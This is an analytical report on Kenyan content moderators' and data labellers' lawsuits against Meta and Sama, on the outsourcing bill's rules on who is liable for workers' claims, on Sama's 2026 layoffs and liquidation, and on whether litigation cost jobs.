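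However, the clause could still protect Meta. It would remove a defence that Sama did not use in 2023, when both companies argued that Sama was the employer. The rule about tools would also help Meta. Justice Ongaya had relied heavily on Meta's moderation system, SRT, when he called Meta the principal employer. Under section 5A, Meta could argue that using a client's system is an ordinary feature of outsourcing and that the contractor is responsible for it. But clause 10 keeps an employer's "agent" within the definition of an employer. Ongaya had called Sama Meta's agent, so the moderators' lawyers could try that argument again.

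In a hypothetical case, a moderator who earned 60,000 shillings a month sues both the contractor and the client. She seeks a year's pay, 720,000 shillings, for unfair dismissal and 20 million shillings for violations of her constitutional rights, the amount each claimant sought for such violations in the moderators' case. The table shows who could have to pay under each interpretation if she won.

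| Claim | Before clause 11 | After, if courts let the client be liable too | After, if courts make only the contractor liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair dismissal, 720,000 shillings | Contractor, and client if the court finds it was also an employer | The same, but the contractor cannot plead that only the client benefited | Contractor only |
| Constitutional rights, 20 million shillings | Either or both, depending on who violated her rights | Either or both | Either or both, if such claims fall outside the clause |

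The last cell depends on an argument by Mercy Mutemi, the lawyer for Motaung and the moderators. She told TIME that the existing cases allege violations of human rights, which the constitution protects, so they could proceed even if employment law changed. If she is right, the narrowest interpretation would free the client from only 3.5% of the money in this example. Her argument is strong because a statute cannot override the constitution, and because Justice Nderi had already held that a company can violate the rights of people it has no contract with. But Meta denies that Kenya's constitution binds it, and a client could argue that "any claim" in clause 11 covers rights violations at work.

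Mutemi's argument also counts against the strongest criticism of the bill, which is partly her own. Nation's *Kenyan draft law sparks outrage for shielding tech companies from lawsuits* reported her saying in August 2025 that the bill "grants immunity to tech companies". But a company that can still face constitutional claims does not have immunity. The bill would shield companies from ordinary employment claims at most. Even that protection would matter to a worker whose contractor has run out of money, a risk that became real when Sama went into liquidation in November 2026.

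The bill as introduced has no provision on cases already in court, so Ruto's intervention is unlikely to remove Meta from the existing suits, although Kenyans.co.ke suggested it could.

### Who wanted the bill

Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader and a member of Ichung'wah's party, argued for the bill much as Ruto had. According to Mzalendo, he told the Senate that Kenyans spoke better English than the Indians and Filipinos who dominated the industry, and that Kenya lagged behind partly because of its laws. Mzalendo also reported that he closed the second reading debate by calling the bill perhaps the boldest reform yet for making the country competitive, and by saying that it did nothing out of the ordinary. He wrote on X that the bill would attract investors without eroding workers' protections, that the sector employed thousands of people and could employ millions, and that "industry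 players" had asked for the change.

He did not identify them, but said the Ministry of Trade and Industry had collected the proposals from companies. SOMO cites a government factsheet that linked the new liability rule to firms wanting to open call centres or outsourcing offices. Meta told TIME that it "has not advocated for changes to these laws". No published evidence contradicts that denial, although Ruto had told Meta about the planned legislation in March. SOMO suggests that Meta may never have needed to ask, because its contractors had made clear that the work could go elsewhere.

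According to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, the workers who challenged the bill said Cheruiyot had confirmed that technology companies threatened to withdraw their investments unless it passed. His quoted posts describe a request from companies that want to expand, not a threat to leave. Ruto's remark about Uganda comes closer to describing one, but he was talking about Sama's plans, not the whole industry's.

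The danger that the work would leave Kenya was real. SOMO cites a media investigation that traced Meta's moderation to Ghana after the dispute in Kenya. Ruto could take that as proof that lawsuits drive jobs away. Mutemi saw it as Meta telling governments, "if you dare to hold us accountable, we will just move". If she is right, each country that lowers its protections gives the next one a reason to do the same, and Kenya would gain little lasting advantage from lowering its own. Mutemi accepted that the law needed updating for platform work, but she objected that this bill gave workers no protection, and she rejected the idea that development required exploitation.

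Odanga Madung, a technology analyst in Nairobi, told TIME that Ruto had campaigned on economic transformation and that lawsuits against the outsourcing sector were getting in the way of it. Madung said Ruto was in effect telling young Kenyans that such cases endangered the future he was trying to secure for them.

### Through the Senate and into the High Court

In March 2025 workers asked to present their concerns about the bill, and in April they submitted four memoranda with proposed amendments, Nation reported. They got no hearing, and said the Senate adopted none of their recommendations. Cheruiyot moved the second reading on 29 May, and senators resumed the debate on 11 June, according to Mzalendo's *The Hansard* (2025). Nation reported that the bill had reached that stage without a committee report. The Senate passed it on 7 August.

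Clause 11 may not have passed the Senate unchanged, because senators could have amended it in committee just before the third reading. Press reports from later in 2025 call the rule on liability "Clause 10". This is more probably a mistake by the reporters or in the workers' court papers than a sign that the Senate had renumbered the bill, because Ichung'wah was still using "Clause 10" for the definitions of employee and employer in July 2026.

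On 12 August, moderators, data labellers and other digital workers held a press conference in Nairobi to oppose the vote. Kinyua, by then president of the Data Labelers Association, warned the National Assembly not to act on a flawed bill. Other gig workers asked the government to amend three clauses that they said favoured foreign investors over local workers, as Kipruto reported in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*.

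By early September, 35 workers had taken the matter to the High Court with the support of The Oversight Lab, an organisation that Mutemi directs. They included ride-hailing drivers as well as moderators and people who train algorithms. They accused the Senate of "legislative capture" by technology companies and of failing to consult the public, as the constitution requires. They wanted the court to declare the Senate's vote unconstitutional and to permanently stop the National Assembly from debating the bill. (Reports give the number of petitioners as 34, 35 or 36. The highest figure counts The Oversight Lab itself.)

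The Senate answered that the case was speculative and that stopping a bill would breach the separation of powers, as Wanjiku (2025) reported in *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law*. The workers replied that the harm had already happened, because the Senate had passed the bill without listening to them.

*Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reports that Justice Bahati Mwamuye sided with the Senate in June 2026. The constitution lets the High Court review laws and official conduct, and he held that an unfinished bill was neither. The National Assembly could still amend or reject the bill, and the workers could present their views there. His reasoning is convincing on liability, since nobody could yet know the final wording, but less so on consultation, because the Senate had already finished its part and a hearing in the National Assembly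 would not correct what the Senate had done. Mwamuye did not decide whether the Senate had consulted properly, and he said that the workers could return to court if a violation occurred.

On 1 July 2026, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported that Ichung'wah, the leader of Ruto's party in the National Assembly, had presented the employment changes to MPs. The report does not name the bill, but the clause he described matches clause 10 of the Senate outsourcing bill. He argued that the existing Employment Act assumed a letter of appointment and a physical workplace, which made it hard for companies to take on remote workers. This is the latest recorded stage of the attempt to change the law, and it came nearly nineteen months after Ruto told Sama that the law had changed.

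## Court hearings, layoffs and Sama's liquidation, 2026

While the outsourcing bill moved through parliament, Motaung's case and the moderators' case were still awaiting trial. The Court of Appeal had ruled in September 2024 that both could go ahead against Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended a large labelling contract with Sama, and by November Sama was selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits, which is what Ruto had warned of, but its earlier statements point to a different cause.

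### The labour court orders witnesses to appear

Justice Nduma Nderi had planned to rule in both cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the rulings without naming a new date, according to AllAfrica's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry From Petitioners* (2026). The rulings were most likely on pre-trial applications, because one moderator, Naftali Wambalo, was still complaining of delay in "the hearing and determination of our petition". Kiana Monique Arendse, the first-named moderator in the suit, said the long dispute had made it harder for her to find work. The moderators considered asking Kenya's chief justice to speed up the cases.

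By April the court had joined the two cases. That month it ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director who had sworn a statement for the company, to face cross-examination, Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* reported. It also ordered several people who had sworn statements for Sama and for the occupational safety authorities to appear. The court refused Sama's request to dismiss an amended version of Motaung's petition and told Sama and Meta to answer it.

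Kenyan courts can decide constitutional petitions on written statements alone, so without the order the workers' lawyers might not have had the chance to cross-examine O'Hanlon. The lawyers say he misled the court by stating that Meta had no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Both points bear on whether Meta was an employer. Cross-examination could supply the evidence from Meta that Justice Ongaya lacked when he decided that question in 2023, in the ruling the Court of Appeal set aside.

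The "setback" in Capital FM's headline was procedural. The court decided who must answer questions and which version of Motaung's claims would go forward, but it found nobody liable. It had not yet set a hearing date, and it is unclear whether it has since.

The moderators may also have better medical evidence than in 2023, when Sama could object that they had produced only one medical report, about a case of insomnia. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw* reports that clinicians assessed 144 Sama moderators and found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. It credits the figures to TIME's 2022 investigation, probably by mistake, since TIME described only two moderators with diagnoses. The figures more likely come from the lawsuit. The assessments would help prove harm, but the moderators would still have to show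 that the work caused it and that Meta or Sama was responsible.

### The smart glasses and the 1,108 redundancies

In late February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, working with the journalist Naipanoi Lepapa, reported that Sama's labellers in Nairobi were watching private footage from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses. The glasses take photos, record video and let the wearer ask questions of Meta's AI, which the labelled footage helps to train. The labellers said they had seen bank details and people having sex, undressing and using the toilet. HapaKenya's *Meta Ends Sama Contract Kenya Amid Legal Turmoil Privacy Scandals* (2026) also lists pornography and conversations about crime and violence.

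Sama had stopped moderating content in 2023 to concentrate on labelling, which seemed less distressing. But labellers have to watch whatever the client sends, and footage from a camera worn all day can be as intimate as anything people post online.

After the reports, regulators were mainly concerned for the people in the footage. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office asked Meta how it handled the recordings, and Kenya's data protection commissioner announced an investigation. In the United States, the Clarkson Law Firm sued on behalf of consumers, alleging that Meta had falsely advertised the glasses as "designed for privacy".

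On 16 April Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 employees in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Most of them worked on the programme that Meta was stopping. Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work. TechCabal's *Sama to lay off over 1,100 Kenyan workers after Meta contract ends* reported that the company intended to continue labelling data and evaluating AI models.

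The Next Web put the workers' notice at six days. Kamau (2026), in *1,100 face job losses as Meta severs ties with Kenyan content moderator*, reported that the dismissals would take effect at the end of April, consistent with the 30 April date one dismissed worker later gave in court papers. Kamau also named Majorel as Sama's replacement, but this seems to be an outdated detail from the 2023 moderation contract.

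Kenyan law entitles people who lose their jobs in this way to at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service, plus notice or pay in lieu (WeeTracker, *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub*). *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026) describes a labeller it calls Grace, who had been at Sama for more than a decade and earned 30,000 shillings (about $230) a month before tax. Ten years' service would entitle her to about 150,000 shillings, or five months' pay. She said Sama had offered only counselling.

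### Why Meta ended the contract

Meta told the BBC that Sama "don't meet our standards", without specifying which standards. Sama said it was "surprised and disappointed" and that nobody had told it of any failure. Wambalo, a co-founder of the Africa Tech Workers Movement, accused Meta of punishing the workers who had spoken to the press. He said the standards it was enforcing were "standards of secrecy". Meta did not respond to that accusation.

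Meta's timing makes sense if it meant confidentiality, which would bring its explanation close to Wambalo's. The timing is hard to explain if Meta meant working conditions, because it had kept Sama as a labelling contractor through TIME's investigation and two lawsuits. In December 2025 Fairwork gave Sama 3 out of 10 for its working conditions, even after documenting 22 changes or new commitments by the company, and the contract continued for another four months.

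Grace also linked the layoffs to the press reports. She worked nights, from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., and said that Meta emptied the labellers' work queues around midnight on the day the Swedish story appeared. She said managers told staff that the story was the reason for the layoffs, and had earlier searched for the leakers, warning that "if we find you, we are going to deal with you". Her report of what managers said is second-hand, but she could see an empty queue for herself. Even so, Meta may have stopped the work to keep more private footage from being seen rather than to punish anyone, or for both reasons.

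The labour rights group Equidem gives another explanation in *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns over Meta’s evasion*, arguing that Meta cut its ties to escape accountability after sustained scrutiny by Kenyan courts. But ending the contract does not remove Meta from the existing lawsuits, and Meta did not leave when the Court of Appeal ruled against it nineteen months earlier.

### A new suit and a public campaign

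In August, Standard Media's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* (Muthoni, 2026) reported a new suit against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million). The suit is separate from the moderators' case and has a different lawyer, Lawrence Kiptanui. The claimants appear under code names. One of them, MAE, said Sama dismissed him on 30 April 2026, three years after the moderators' case began. He labelled images, video and audio, so the headline's use of "moderators" is misleading.

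MAE said that all the material he received from his first day was sexual, that some of it showed children between 13 and 18, and that his job description had not mentioned sexual material. When he objected, he said, Sama gave him a non-disclosure agreement to sign. He later worked on "live AI", a project for the smart glasses in which he watched bombings and gunfights in real time. He alleges that Sama declared the workers redundant to frustrate their complaints. Another claimant, DHM, produced a work schedule of seven hours with 46 minutes of breaks and 28 minutes for well-being. From 14 January, he said, the hours rose to eight hours and 26 minutes and the break fell to half an hour.

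The claimants want the court to cancel the non-disclosure agreements, which would let former labellers describe the work without fear of a claim from Sama. An exit form in the court papers required them to keep silent for five years. Each claimant is also asking for 100 million shillings, nearly twice the 51 million in damages that each claimant in the moderators' case wants. For 30 people that makes 3 billion shillings, so either the total in Muthoni's report is wrong or the suit has 36 claimants.

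The complaints that followed in November look more like a campaign than another lawsuit. Nabiswa reported in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers were "seeking accountability" for exploitative conditions. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, Ngugi (2026) described a public statement in which The Oversight Lab, Mercy Mutemi's organisation, called for compensation, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. It is unclear whether these workers have filed their own suit or how many are already claimants in existing ones.

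### What Sama's liquidation means for the workers

TIME reported on 9 November 2026 that Sama was winding down its operations and liquidating its assets. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) is based on a letter in which Sama told its creditors of the closure and cited lawsuits. Less than seven months earlier, Sama had said that it would continue without the Meta contract.

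In a liquidation, a liquidator sells the company's assets and pays its creditors in an order set by law. Lenders with security over particular assets usually come first. Kenya's Insolvency Act then puts unpaid wages and redundancy pay, up to a limit, ahead of ordinary debts. A labeller whom Sama still owes severance would therefore be better placed than a moderator seeking damages for trauma. The moderator must win the case before Sama owes anything, and would then share what is left with the ordinary creditors.

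The effect on the workers' lawsuits depends on which company is being liquidated. Motaung and the moderators sued Samasource Kenya EPZ, the Kenyan subsidiary of Sama, which has its headquarters in San Francisco. If the subsidiary stays out of liquidation, the suits against it can continue, but it may have little money without its parent. If a Kenyan court orders its liquidation, the workers will need the court's permission to continue suing it.

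An American parent can also liquidate outside bankruptcy court, for example by handing its assets to someone who sells them for the creditors. Mondaq's *Alternatives to Bankruptcy* notes that some managers find bankruptcy unattractive because a trustee may investigate claims against them and the owners. If Sama chose one of these alternatives, its former workers could lose a possible way to learn where the money went.

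The claims against Meta survive because the workers sued it as a defendant in its own right. Sama's disappearance from Nairobi should not affect jurisdiction either. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that, in the separate suit over hateful posts in Ethiopia, the High Court relied on Facebook having a content review centre in Nairobi when the petition was filed. Meta had told the court that Sama stopped that work three months after the filing.

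Sama's liquidation makes Meta's liability far more important, because nearly all the damages the moderators want would come from Meta and Sama. If Sama can't pay and the court clears Meta, the moderators could win against Sama and still receive almost nothing.

Sama's liquidation may also complicate the trial. People who swore statements for Sama have less reason to return for cross-examination once the company has closed, and Meta could blame a contractor that is no longer there to reply. The workers' lawyers will want Sama's records before a liquidator disposes of them, especially the outsourcing contract that was missing from the evidence in 2023. Meta should be able to supply its own agreements, though.

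### Did the lawsuits cost jobs?

Sama's letter is the best evidence for Ruto's argument that lawsuits drive jobs away. But in earlier closures, the companies gave other reasons or blamed court orders rather than the lawsuits themselves.

| Date | Employer | Jobs lost | Employer's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Sama (moderation) | About 200 | Economic climate |
| December 2023 | Majorel | More than 200 | Court orders in the moderators' case |
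| April 2026 | Sama (mostly labelling for Meta) | 1,108 | Meta ended the contract |
| November 2026 | Sama (remaining operations) | Unknown | Lawsuits |

Majorel's cuts have the most direct link to litigation, but they account for only about 200 of the roughly 1,500 job losses for which figures are known. Sama's 1,108 redundancies are much harder to attribute to the courts. Meta kept buying labelling from Sama for nearly four years after Motaung sued, but stopped within two months of the Swedish reports. In April, Sama attributed the layoffs to Meta's decision.

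Sama may still be right that the lawsuits forced it into liquidation. Damages in the moderators' case alone could reach about $65 million, nearly 17 times the value of Sama's Meta contract in 2022. No court had awarded any of this, but a lender or buyer would have to consider the risk, and Sama had to pay lawyers in the meantime. But a company writing to its creditors has a reason to blame lawsuits rather than its own dependence on one client. TechCabal had described the Kenyan industry as relying on a few large American technology companies. The most plausible explanation is that losing Meta's work left Sama too weak to withstand its legal risks, but nobody can say how much each contributed without Sama's financial accounts.

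Ruto could argue more broadly that any public conflict scares clients away. The glasses dispute supports that argument better than it supports his complaint about lawsuits. But the Senate outsourcing bill would not have prevented the dispute, because the bill changes who is responsible for employees' claims and does not stop workers from talking to journalists or a client from ending a contract.

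Arends reports that Kenya's government celebrated a $10 million pledge by ADEC Innovations, an outsourcing company based in the Philippines, tied to 2,000 jobs. If ADEC creates them all, they would more than replace the 1,108 jobs at Sama and supply 0.2% of the million that Ruto promised. The pledge shows that Kenya could still attract an outsourcing company while the suits were pending and the bill had not become law, but not how many others, if any, the lawsuits deterred. It is also unclear how many people the industry employed in Kenya in 2026. Automation makes the effect of the lawsuits harder to isolate, because clients may need fewer labellers whatever the courts decide.

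It is also unclear whether Ruto or any of his ministers commented on Meta's withdrawal or Sama's liquidation. Kings Korodi, a co-founder of Techworker Community Africa, told Arends that the government neglects labour protection because it is "incentivized to attract outsourcing investment". Gathimba goes further and argues that the government has effectively taken Meta's side. Its support for the companies' appeals against the 2023 job-protection orders fits that description, but its lawyer had stayed neutral on whether the moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.
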